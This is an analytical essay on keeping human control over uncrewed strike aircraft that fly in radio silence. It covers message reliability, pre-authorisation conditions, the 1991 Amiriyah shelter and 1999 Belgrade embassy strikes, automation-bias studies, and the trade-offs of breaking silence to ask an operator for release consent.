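| Chance of a shared cause (c) | Miss rate, one broadcast | Miss rate, three broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 5% | 1.0% |
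| 4% | 5% | 4.0% |

If a shared cause blocks all three broadcasts in 1 percent of cases, the message fails to get through about 80 times as often as the simple calculation predicts. Repetition works better if the sender spaces the messages out and uses different routes, such as a satellite and a relay aircraft on another frequency. Someone still has to estimate c, and *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the probability of a message failing is often hard to characterise in practice. The Air Force's 95 percent came from tests in which no enemy was trying to interfere. A reviewer should ask for a figure that includes jamming and the terrain along the actual route.

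### Why the sender cannot be sure

With one-way messages, the controller never learns whether an order arrived. A reply would help, but no number of replies can make both sides certain. This is the coordinated attack, or two generals, problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray formulated in 1978. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends a reply. B now won't attack without knowing that the reply arrived, so A has to confirm it, and so on.

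Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that this never ends. Suppose some number of delivered messages is enough, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other one must attack even if the messenger is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this number was the smallest. The number cannot be zero either, because B would then know nothing of the plan. *Common knowledge revisited* states that any procedure that rules out attacking alone guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

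The problem can be solved if both sides accept a small risk that only one of them will act. In one method, a party picks a secret random number, and each side acts only if the number of messages exchanged reaches it. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, show that with R rounds of messages the worst-case risk can be as low as 1/R but no lower, which is 10 percent for ten rounds and 1 percent for a hundred. Both sides transmit in every round, so an aircraft in strict silence can't complete one.

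A strike by one aircraft is easier than the generals' attack because, under the go-ahead rule, only the aircraft has to act, and it can do so safely without the controller knowing that the message arrived. The difficulty returns when somebody else's safety depends on the order. If a controller recalls an aircraft because friendly troops are about to enter the target area, the troops can't assume that the recall worked. They need either a reply from the aircraft or a time after which it will no longer attack.

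An emission plan might permit the aircraft to send one short reply confirming that it received an order. If orders and replies each get through 95 percent of the time, the controller receives this confirmation in about 90 percent of cases. If no reply comes, there is an almost even chance that the aircraft received the order and only its reply was lost.

### Faults that the controller cannot see

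A healthy aircraft in radio silence and one that has crashed both send nothing. Some faults leave the aircraft flying but make it dangerous. If its receiver fails, it returns home with its weapons under the go-ahead rule, but under the recall rule it attacks and nobody can stop it. If its navigation drifts, it may be in the wrong place even though its instruments show it on course. An inertial system without outside corrections typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, or more than 7 km after four hours.

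Several safeguards can limit the harm without requiring anyone to notice the fault:

| Safeguard | What the aircraft does | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Locks its weapons after a set time | A clock error |
| Geographic limit | Locks its weapons outside a set area | A position error |
| Default return | Turns back at a set point, or when test messages stop | Damage, or too little fuel |
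| Scheduled check-in | Sends a short status report | Jamming, or a decision to stay silent |

The limits need margins that match the likely errors. A geographic limit drawn 2 km from a town gives little protection if the aircraft's position may be wrong by 7 km. Giving the lock its own clock and position source also helps, because a fault in the mission computer could otherwise disable the lock too.

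A check-in is the only safeguard in the table that gives the controller any information, and it requires the aircraft to transmit. The U.S. Naval Institute recommends that ships in radio silence borrow the submarine practice of communicating in prearranged windows. The aircraft and its controller should share a schedule that looks random to an enemy. A fault can go unnoticed for as long as the gap between windows. With hourly check-ins, an aircraft can fly 900 km after a fault before the controller has reason to suspect one.

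Even then, a missed check-in may mean either that the aircraft is faulty or that its report was lost. Suppose 2 percent of aircraft develop a serious fault before the first window, and 5 percent of reports from healthy aircraft get lost. After one missed report, the chance that the aircraft is faulty is about 29 percent. After two in a row, it is about 89 percent if the losses are independent, but jamming can cause consecutive losses. The emission plan should therefore specify what the controller does after the first miss and after the second. With an expiring go-ahead, the controller can stop renewing it and wait for the time limit to pass. Under the recall rule, the controller can only broadcast a recall to an aircraft that may have no working receiver. An aircraft that fails over enemy territory may also come down there, as a Russian S-70 did in Ukraine in 2024, and its own side may not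 know where the wreck is.

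## Putting human judgement into the mission plan

When an uncrewed aircraft attacks in radio silence, people have to decide before take-off what a crew could decide once the target came into view. Cruise missiles already work this way. According to a US Air Force survey quoted in Frontline's *F-117A Stealth*, the missiles of 1991 each needed a lengthy targeting process and could not be retargeted after launch. A receive-only aircraft is less rigid because it can accept a recall, but the plan has to cover anything its controllers can't learn during the flight.

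### Who decides what before take-off

*Cockpit or Command Center?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the six-stage cycle behind American air campaigns. The overall commander sets objectives. Targeting staff review and rank proposed targets, and the commander approves the resulting list. Planners work out what the available weapons would do to each target and how many sorties to assign, then publish a daily order setting out what each unit will fly. The air commander directs the operation and can redirect aircraft while it is under way. Assessment of the results informs every stage.

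In the 1991 Gulf War, the American air commander gave much of this work to a cell of planners, military lawyers and logisticians. According to West's US Army monograph, *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike* (2020), the cell first decided whether a target was militarily necessary and then how much damage was required, which determined the weapon and the aircraft. Pentagon lawyers ruled out a triumphal arch and a statue of Saddam Hussein because they were only symbols. Orders to pilots often specified which corner, vent or door to hit. Arkin (1997), in *Baghdad. The Urban Sanctuary in Desert Storm?*, adds that planners labelled parts of a city map "residential" or "industrial", for example, and flagged targets near hospitals or mosques.

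F-117 pilots also carried maps that marked foreign embassies. An uncrewed aircraft needs this information as coordinates it must not attack, and somebody has to load them.

| Step | Who normally decides | What a silent mission then fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Analysts propose, a commander approves | What the object is, where it is and why it matters |
| Legal review | Lawyers advise, a commander decides | A finding that the target is lawful, on the facts known that day |
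| No-strike check | Analysts compare the target with a list of protected sites | The list as it stood that day |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Analysts estimate, a commander accepts or refuses | Assumptions about who will be nearby, and when |
| Choice of weapon | Planners | The size of the blast |
| Aim point and timing | Planners, with some adjustment by a pilot | The place and hour of impact |

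The estimate of civilian harm goes out of date fastest. Analysts identify the buildings in the area the weapon could damage and assume how many people are in each by day and by night. A barracks may remain a barracks for years, but an office block that is empty at 3 a.m. is full by 9 a.m. An estimate that was sound for the planned time can therefore be wrong if the aircraft arrives late.

### Conditions on pre-authorisation

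Pre-authorisation can carry several conditions, all of which the commander sets before take-off:

| Condition | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Named target | One bunker, at given coordinates | The coordinates belong to another building |
| Area | No weapon may land outside a 200-metre circle | Civilians are inside the circle |
| Time window | 2:00 to 2:20 a.m. | Civilians arrive before or during the window |
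| Sensor match | The infrared picture must match a reference image | The reference image shows the wrong building |
| Abort criteria | No release if people or vehicles are within 150 metres | The people are indoors |

Each condition covers some of the gaps in the others, so the aircraft should have to meet all of them before releasing a weapon. This will prevent some strikes. Five independent conditions that each pass 95 percent of the time will all pass only 77 percent of the time. Strikes by crewed aircraft have also ended without a drop. Arkin counts 301 F-117 strikes on Baghdad targets in 1991, of which 96 ended this way, including all 35 on the night of 26 February.

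A unit whose aircraft keep returning with their bombs will be tempted to loosen the image-match requirement or reduce the 150-metre distance. The commander approved both, so changing either should require the commander's approval again, even if an engineer regards the change as a software setting.

### A building, a radar and a vehicle

For a fixed building, as at Fordow, the plan can specify the position, the weapon and the aim point. But the building's use and the people in or near it can change.

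A relocatable radar travels on trucks. If it moves once a day on average, at unpredictable times, there is a 12 percent chance that it has moved within three hours of last being observed. The mission plan must therefore specify what the aircraft does if the radar is gone. If the aircraft returns home, the decision to attack stays with the people who approved that radar at that place. If it searches within 20 km, those people have approved an attack on any radar of that type in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. The aircraft may recognise the radar's signal, but no analyst has checked what is beside the radar at the new site.

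With a moving vehicle, even the choice of target is uncertain. At 60 km/h, the vehicle could be 180 km away after three hours, so the aircraft has to recognise it among other traffic. Suppose a search area contains one missile launcher and 200 ordinary trucks, and the software recognises 90 percent of launchers but mistakes 1 percent of trucks for launchers. On average it will report 0.9 launchers and 2 trucks, so about two matches in three will be trucks. If planners can narrow the search to an area with the launcher and only 20 trucks, about four matches in five will be the launcher. The software is equally accurate in both cases. Most of the improvement comes from human knowledge of where to look, which planners tend to lack when the target is moving.

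*Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, is about attacks in which planners don't set the time and place of each use of force, and sensors compare what they detect with stored target profiles. The hunt for a vehicle and a wide search for a radar both fit that description, but a timed strike on a named building doesn't.

### How quickly the last look goes out of date

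Suppose nobody but the enemy's soldiers was near the target at the last look, and the chance that civilians arrive is 5 percent in each hour. The chance that none arrive in three hours is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, so the chance that some do is about 14 percent. In general, after t hours it is 1 − 0.95^t:

| Hours since the last look | Chance that civilians have arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
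| 3 | 14% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 18 | 60% |

In 50 strikes with a three-hour gap between the last observation of the target and weapon release, civilians would arrive unseen at about seven of the targets, though some might leave before the attack. The gap starts when a sensor records the scene, no matter how recently the commander signed the order. If a satellite took the photograph six hours before take-off and the flight lasts four hours, the information is ten hours old when the aircraft releases its weapon.

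A recent look at the target by another source helps a great deal. If a satellite sees no civilians 20 minutes before release, the chance that some arrive afterwards is under 2 percent. If it sees some, the controller still has to get a recall to the aircraft or withhold the go-ahead. Without another source, the aircraft would have to break radio silence to ask.

The 5 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody is likely to have a measured rate for a particular street in wartime. Arrivals also vary with the time of day. A school may be empty for twelve hours and then fill in fifteen minutes, so a planner needs to know the daily pattern of arrivals as well as the age of the photograph.

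### What an onboard sensor could notice

An infrared camera can keep working in radio silence. If its picture is one degree wide and 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers about 17 cm from 10 km away, so a person half a metre wide is about three pixels across. From 30 km, the same person is about one pixel across. Software could detect that a radar has gone, a building has already collapsed, vehicles have parked outside or warm figures are crossing a yard, but with only three pixels across a person, it could hardly distinguish soldiers from farm workers.

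If such a camera detects 80 percent of arrivals and the aircraft then does not release its weapon, the 14 percent risk falls to about 3 percent. But cloud or a roof can reduce that detection rate to zero. A camera above the target cannot show what people use a basement for, or whether an analyst in another country looked up the wrong address. The law of war obliges attackers to cancel a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. For an aircraft in strict silence, this can become apparent only through what the sensors detect or what somebody else finds out.

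### The Amiriyah shelter, February 1991

At 4:30 a.m. on 13 February 1991, two F-117s bombed a hardened building in Amiriyah, a residential district of Baghdad. West writes that each dropped one 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb. Both bombs broke through the roof and set the building on fire but left the surrounding neighbourhood untouched.

Hundreds of civilians were asleep inside. The Middle East branch of Human Rights Watch interviewed witnesses within weeks. Human Rights Watch put the dead at 200 to 300, while West gives more than 400. A Jordanian who lost his wife and children said that families had begun sleeping there soon after the air war started. His family went at about 5 p.m. and came home at about 7 a.m. He and other men stayed away to give the women and children privacy.

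American planners knew the building as the Al Firdos bunker. On the day of the attack, an American general said that it had been an air-raid shelter in 1985 and that Iraq had since upgraded it to a command post. Planners added it to the target list after two or three weeks of intercepting military communications from it and seeing military vehicles outside. Another general cited barbed wire and a camouflaged roof, but a European journalist who went up on the roof that day found neither.

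The two sides never agreed on what the building was. An engineer from the Swedish company that built it said such bunkers had a civilian shelter on the top floor and a communications centre below, so each side may have been partly right. The official account is that nobody involved in planning the attack knew about the civilians. But West reports unofficial comments that some Americans knew officials' families were sheltering there and meant the strike as a warning to Saddam. She writes that the strike was illegal if this is true. The intelligence that could settle the question was still secret when she wrote in 2020.

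The pilots had orders to bring their bombs home if they couldn't get a clear fix on the target, but that night they got one. The building had the right shape and location, and at 4:30 a.m. the families were indoors, out of sight. An uncrewed aircraft programmed with every condition in the earlier table would probably have released its bomb too.

Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly suggested that the civilians might have gone in after dark, "when we weren't up there looking". Human Rights Watch replied that this did not explain why nobody saw them leave in the morning, as they had been doing for weeks by the Jordanian's account. A photograph taken at noon, when the families were away, or at 4 a.m., when they were inside, would not have shown them. Planners needed pictures from around 5 p.m. and 7 a.m., and had particular reason to get them because they knew the building had been a shelter.

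Planners could also have asked for a public warning that the building was now a military target. Human Rights Watch argued that such a warning was required before any attack. West objects to the reliance on satellites and intercepted signals. The United States had no publicly acknowledged human sources in Baghdad, and from the air the bunker appeared to have only a military use.

After the attack, according to Arkin, Washington insisted on approving every target in the city. That gave the decision to more senior officials, but with the same photographs they would have had no better idea of who was inside.

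### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, a B-2 crew dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy, believing it was the Yugoslav army's procurement headquarters. The bombs killed three journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), the text of the American explanation to Beijing, traces the error to a map exercise in April.

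CIA officers had proposed the headquarters as a target and knew its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the strike required coordinates. None of the three maps they used showed the building. One officer took the addresses of two hotels and a party office about a mile away and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti. Soldiers use this technique to find approximate locations. It assumes that parallel streets have the same house numbers at corresponding points, but these streets did not. The technique led the officer to a building about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

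The reviews that followed could have caught the mistake. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the no-strike list covered every embassy in the city, along with churches, schools, hospitals and mosques. But China had moved its embassy in 1996, and American databases of protected sites still had the old address. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book.

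Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, testimony by the head of the CIA, explains why more reviews didn't help. Three meetings at the CIA considered the target without asking how anyone had located it. The file contained no caution about the location, so military staffs in Europe and Washington assumed it was accurate. They checked the coordinates against a database, but an analyst had already entered the same coordinates there. The reviews all failed because none of them independently checked the location.

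One intelligence officer did have doubts. He had learned of the proposal by chance and remembered that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening he found information that supported him. He then left for a training course and came back on the afternoon of 7 May. He discovered that the building was on that night's list, called Naples again and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. People later disagreed about what he had said. Those in Europe thought he meant the building was a different but still legitimate target.

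The bombs fell at 5:46 p.m. Washington time, so he had a few hours at most. B-2 crews could receive new orders by satellite radio that year, so the lack of a link probably didn't prevent a recall. The doubt never reached anyone with the authority to order one. A recall procedure for a silent aircraft therefore has to specify whom a worried analyst should call and who may stop a strike while someone checks.

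The crew flew the mission as planned. Pickering said they were flying too fast and too high to make out a flag at night. These accounts come from the government that dropped the bombs, and China rejected them as unconvincing. But the government admitted so many failures by so many offices that its accounts are hard to read as an attempt to protect anyone except the crew.

### Whether control in the plan is real control

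An uncrewed aircraft flying either plan would have hit the same building, so having a crew at the release point didn't provide the control people might expect. This supports Merel Ekelhof's argument in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that any analysis of human control should centre on the targeting process in which people exercise it. Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, put this argument to governments debating autonomous weapons. At a meeting in Geneva, reported in Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018), she explained NATO's six-phase targeting process to diplomats. In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), she suggests that "meaningful human control", the favoured phrase in the debate, may not be the best description of the human role.

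On this view, the analyst who locates a building, the lawyer who reviews it and the commander who approves it each exercise part of the control, and anyone who examines only the moment of release will miss most of it. Britain made a similar argument in its 2018 paper on human-machine touchpoints, the points at which people can influence a weapon. The chair of the Geneva talks had drawn a diagram running from research and testing through deployment and command to use and abort. The British paper added national policy, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records.

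The argument also has some legal support. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that states may often lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided the state follows steps like NATO's and humans decide when and how to use the weapon under "the conditions ruling at the time". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) adds that the machine itself need not judge whether a target is lawful, because people can ensure this in other ways.

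The main objection is that planners can't foresee the scene at impact. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group that campaigns for arms control of military robots, call it overly permissive to treat planning as sufficient, a position they associate with the Dutch government. They find other proposals too restrictive, and blame both faults on the search for one formula for every weapon and use. *Shifting definitions?*, by the campaign group Article 36, asked Britain to spell out the control it would keep over force against targets "in particular places and at particular points in time". According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018), the researcher Anja Dahlmann presented "boxed autonomy" as the scenario with the least human control. In it, people gather all the information and set all the safeguards in advance, and the machine follows preset procedures if it detects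 a problem. A fully pre-authorised strike in strict radio silence comes close to this scenario.

Roorda's own condition supports the objection. People who planned a silent mission hours ago know the conditions only as of when they last looked. They can choose the target, establish its location and decide how large a bomb to use, and doing this better would have saved the people killed in Belgrade. They have much less control over who is nearby at impact, and adding another lawyer or general to the process doesn't increase it unless that person brings newer information.

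## Deciding whether to break silence to ask for release consent

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is flying in radio silence, a few minutes from a defended target, when its camera detects a missile launcher that was not in the plan and that no human has approved for attack. BAE Systems, the British manufacturer, showed visitors a similar scenario at the 2016 Farnborough air show. According to AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described*, the aircraft goes silent, detects some missile sites and compares their positions with data it received earlier from an early warning aircraft. It then renews contact so that a mission commander on the ground can review the target and give permission. This means the aircraft transmits while close to the defences it was hiding from.

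### Timing the exchange

At 100 kilobits per second, a 200-bit text message takes 2 milliseconds to send. A 100-kilobyte image contains 800,000 bits and takes 8 seconds. The other steps usually take longer, and the times for them in this table are assumptions:

| Step | Text only | With one image |
|---|---|---|
| Aim the antenna and connect | 3 s | 3 s |
| Send the request | 0.002 s | 8 s |
| Travel through a high-orbit satellite, both ways | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
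| Operator notices the request and opens it | 5 s | 5 s |
| Operator reviews it | 10 s | 20 s |
| Aircraft receives the answer and checks its code | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | about 20 s | about 38 s |
| Distance flown at 250 m/s | 5 km | 9 km |

The aircraft flies 5 km during the 20-second review alone. Sending text instead of an image shortens the distance flown by only a few kilometres, but it greatly reduces exposure, because the image takes 4,000 times as long to send.

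A real link may be slower. Link 16 uses time slots of 7.8125 milliseconds, each holding up to twelve 75-bit words, according to Sorroche (2005) in *Tactical Digital Information Link-Technical Advice and Lexicon for Enabling Simulation (TADIL-TALES)*. A 200-bit request needs three words, so it fits in one slot, but the aircraft has to wait for its turn. With one slot every 12 seconds, it waits 6 seconds on average and flies 1.5 km before sending anything. Link 16 is poorly suited to sending the image because the whole network carries only about 115 kilobits per second and other aircraft need most of that. Ghashghai (2004), in *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a study for the US Air Force, puts the system's capacity at only a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, the image would take 160 seconds to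 send, and the aircraft would fly 40 km in that time.

The operator must answer before the aircraft reaches its release point. If the aircraft has to drop its bomb 15 km from the target, it must start the image exchange at least 24 km away. At that distance, each pixel of the infrared camera in the earlier example covers about 42 cm, so a person is roughly one pixel wide. Waiting until the aircraft is closer gives the operator a better picture but leaves no time for an answer unless the aircraft circles for another pass. A full circle in a steep turn takes about 90 seconds, covers about 23 km, and exposes every side of the aircraft to nearby radars.

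An answer can also come too late. Consent should therefore apply only to the object in the request, at the position reported there, and expire after a stated time such as one minute. If it expires, the aircraft has to transmit again to renew it. Delays grow when one person supervises several aircraft. If four of them ask at once and each review takes 20 seconds, the last aircraft flies 15 km before the operator opens its request.

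In the Taranis flight tests that AIN describes, the uncrewed aircraft sent the mission commander an image of a possible target and set up an attack only if the commander approved. Tomkins's *Tomahawk demos new cruise missile capabilities* (2015) reports a similar exchange with a cruise missile over a far greater distance. The missile took a photograph, sent it to a headquarters by satellite and circled while it waited for instructions. Controllers in Bahrain then directed it to a new aim point off California, which it hit. Defense Media Network's *Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Network-enabled Tomahawk* adds that this was the only real missile in a large salvo and that controllers handled the others in simulation. The test showed that people half a world away can redirect a weapon after receiving one picture from it. But the picture showed simulated bomb damage, so nobody had to use it to decide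 whether a target was lawful, and Defense Media Network does not say how long the exchange took.

### What a person can judge from text or one image

A 200-bit message can hold a position accurate to a few metres (about 48 bits), the time of day (17), one of a thousand categories of object (10), the software's confidence (7), and counts of nearby people and vehicles (12). That leaves about 100 bits for correcting errors and proving who sent the message.

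With this text, an operator can check the position against the no-strike list, check for friendly troops nearby and look for a recent satellite photograph. None of this confirms that the object is a launcher, because the text will describe a launcher even if the software has mistaken a truck for one. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the American advocacy group ARI, imagines an officer who has time to read the software's confidence score but not to ask what might be wrong with it. ARI calls her "in the loop in name only". The score can also mislead an officer who has plenty of time, as in the earlier search among 200 trucks, where most matches were false.

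An image lets the operator check the label. The operator may recognise an ordinary truck, or see that the launcher is parked against a house or that people are near it. One frame doesn't show whether those people are walking towards the launcher or away from it, and a second frame would take another 8 seconds to send. Neither frame would show people indoors, such as the families at Amiriyah.

The aircraft could send a 10-kilobyte crop of the image in 0.8 seconds, but software would choose the crop and might cut out a bus at the edge of the picture. The aircraft would use the same few seconds better by sending a coarse view of the whole scene with a sharp crop of the target.

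### Evidence on rushed approval

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, in some trials from an AI and in others from a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers estimate from their model that, when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

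The researchers also classify 44 percent of the cadets' trials as rejections of correct advice. But the AI was right in only about half the trials, so this figure appears to include trials in which cadets kept an answer that the AI agreed with. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a hurried officer would refuse nearly half of all rightful strikes.

Other participants trusted an AI far too much. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a series of pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, which participants did not know was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy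 fell from 72 to 54 percent. The researchers did not intend the task to model real targeting, and participants could take as long as they liked to make the final decision.

Kahn's cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features and could check the advice against what they saw, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check it against. An operator who receives only text is closer to Holbrook's participants, which is a reason to send a picture despite the longer transmission. The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A designer could copy this by showing the operator the picture before the software's label.

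Two other studies varied time pressure. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009) found that hurried participants in a simulated drone search for targets relied more on an automated aid. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical image analysis, found that time pressure did not make people give in to wrong AI advice more often, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

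Picture quality may affect an operator's decision more than an AI label does. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets watch videos as if operating a gun by remote control. AI labels, whether right or wrong, made no significant difference to their decisions to shoot. Darker, blurred video cut correct decisions from 77.6 to 69.4 percent. Cadets did worst when the man in the video held an oddly shaped camera. With a wrong label on clear video, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when a uniformed man held a rifle and 32 percent when he held the camera, which means most cadets would have shot him. An operator looking at a grainy infrared still image has less information than the cadets had.

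Evidence from real operations is harder to interpret. Early press reports said Israeli operators had only seconds to check each target that the Lavender software proposed in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders would accept. They also cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under stress. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Washington research centre CSET, concludes that training and procedures can reduce overreliance on such systems, but that mishaps remain possible, especially under stress.

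### Other choices at the release point

| Choice | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before entering the defended area | Fewer listeners in range | The aircraft cannot yet see the target |
| Ask only when something departs from the plan | Most flights stay silent | Nobody learns of changes the software misses |
| Ask through another aircraft | A short link in a narrow beam | The other aircraft may have to transmit |
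| Attack under pre-authorisation | No transmission | Covers only what a human has approved |
| Leave without attacking | No transmission and no wrongful strike | The target survives |

Asking for consent before entering the defended area suits a fixed target. If the area begins 150 km from the target, the aircraft crosses its edge ten minutes before reaching the target. At the earlier rate of 5 percent an hour, the chance that civilians arrive in those ten minutes is under 1 percent. The aircraft's camera is no use at that distance, so the operator needs a fresh picture from a satellite or another aircraft. This method does not work for a launcher that the aircraft discovers inside the area.

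An aircraft that requests consent only for departures from the plan saves its transmissions for the cases that seem to need them, but it relies on its software to identify those cases. If the software detects 80 percent of the people who have arrived near a target, its requests will omit the other 20 percent. The same fault that leads the aircraft to attack the wrong object can also prevent it from requesting consent for that object.

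If the consent request goes through another aircraft, somebody has to decide whether the person on board answers it or passes it on. CSIS suggests that this choice should depend on the mission. Command centres have a wider view and suit planned attacks on supply lines. CSIS prefers control from a nearby cockpit for flights that search an area for mobile targets, because the situation changes quickly. A pilot there may answer sooner but know less than a command centre about what is next to the target.

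Pre-authorisation to attack a radar doesn't cover the launcher just because it is parked nearby. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that its CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", which rules out attacking the launcher without asking. It also says that a human operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". If that requires an open two-way link, a CCA can never be silent in the strict sense used here. American test teams already make their software request permission before simulated shots, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026).

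If the aircraft leaves, it can still store the picture and send it once it is out of range of most listeners, so that people can examine it properly and send something else. But the launcher may have moved by then, and if it is about to fire on a city, people could die because of the delay.

### When silence is worth less

The case for staying silent weakens once the defender has detected the aircraft. If a fire-control radar is already tracking it, the defender learns little from a 2-millisecond message. A brief sweep by a search radar is weaker evidence of detection, because the defender may not have noticed an echo or may have lost it. The aircraft's radar warning receiver can indicate which type of radar is illuminating it, though not with certainty, and can't detect a passive radar or an observer on the ground with binoculars. An emission plan could allow requests for consent only after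 the receiver identifies a tracking radar, but it should account for other aircraft in the raid that the defender has not found.

The first explosion also alerts the defender to the attack. After that, radio silence can still hide where the aircraft has gone, but not the fact that a raid is happening. A planner can therefore have the aircraft attack an approved building first and request consent to attack any unexpected targets afterwards. However, a mobile launcher's crew will also hear the explosion and may drive away.

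### Weighing the risk of asking

Let p be the chance that asking leads a human to stop a wrongful strike, H the harm this averts, q the added chance of losing the aircraft by transmitting, and L the cost of that loss. Asking is worthwhile when

p × H > q × L

With p at 2 percent and q at 10 percent, H must be more than five times L. Over 100 such requests, the commander would lose ten more aircraft and stop two wrongful strikes. Other assumptions give very different answers:

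| Case | p | q | Asking is worthwhile if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 10% | 5 times the loss |
| Link that is harder to detect | 2% | 1% | 0.5 times the loss |
| Text in place of an image | 0.2% | 1% | 5 times the loss |
| Launcher among 20 trucks | 9% | 10% | 1.1 times the loss |
| Launcher among 200 trucks | 34% | 10% | 0.3 times the loss |

In the third row, text is ten times safer to send, but the operator is also ten times less likely to catch a mistake, so the two effects cancel out. The last two rows use the earlier search example and assume the operator recognises half of the misidentified trucks. Asking is most valuable when the software is most likely to be wrong, usually after it has searched a wide area for a mobile target.

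The formula also depends on an unstated assumption that the aircraft will attack if it doesn't ask. If the aircraft must instead leave unapproved targets alone, silence causes no wrongful strikes, and the reason to ask is to get permission for rightful ones. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of approval times the value of the strike exceeds q × L. With a 50 percent chance of approval and the same 10 percent risk, the strike has to be worth more than a fifth of the aircraft's value. A programme office that uses the first formula to justify silence has assumed that the aircraft may attack without consent.

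A human can also wrongly stop a lawful strike. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists the outcomes when an operator and a machine each judge whether a target is protected and either can prevent the attack. They attack a protected target only if both are wrong, but spare a lawful one if either is wrong. If each misjudges 10 percent of protected targets and 10 percent of lawful ones, and their errors are independent, they attack 1 percent of protected targets and spare 19 percent of lawful ones. An operator who sees only the software's text does not judge independently, so the share of protected targets attacked could be much closer to 10 percent. The formula accounts for wrongful refusals if their probability, multiplied by the value of the lost strike, is added to the right-hand side.

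### The missing measurement

No public trial appears to have measured q, the added chance of losing an aircraft because of one short transmission. Published flight tests usually report whether a link worked. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Flight testing validates waveform capability* describes a two-and-a-half-hour airborne test of a jam-resistant satellite signal. Defence Connect reports a demonstration in which two aircraft established a hard-to-intercept link and flew a simulated reconnaissance mission. Ghashghai calculates how far away a listener could detect transmissions at various data rates and warns that sending large amounts of data can compromise a stealthy aircraft, but she expressly leaves out how detection would affect the aircraft's survival.

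Not every detection leads to a hit, so q must be smaller than the chance that somebody hears the message. Measuring q would require many runs against a realistic defence, some silent and some with a transmission, each continued to a simulated missile shot. Even 300 runs with a transmission and no losses would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk of loss was below about 1 percent. A reviewer should therefore expect the figure for q to come from a simulation, and ask how the answer changes if that figure is ten times too high. If q is 1 percent instead of 10 in the starting example, asking is the better choice whenever the harm exceeds half the loss.

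### Lives and aircraft on one scale

The formula requires civilian deaths and the loss of an aircraft to be expressed in the same unit. If a request for consent carries a 10 percent risk of losing a $30 million aircraft, the expected loss is $3 million. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025) gives a cost of $3.64 million for one current Tomahawk, so the US Navy spends more than that each time it fires one. If each request has a 2 percent chance of stopping a wrongful strike, the expected cost is $150 million per wrongful strike stopped. A commander who thinks that is too much has implicitly put a price on the lives of the civilians the strike would kill.

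The price of the aircraft understates the loss, because an enemy may learn secrets from the wreck and troops who were relying on the aircraft may die without it. When lives are at stake on both sides, comparing them is at least less strange. But without a pilot on board, there is no risk to a crew, which is the largest item on the right-hand side of the formula for a crewed bomber. This makes it harder to justify silence by the danger of transmitting.

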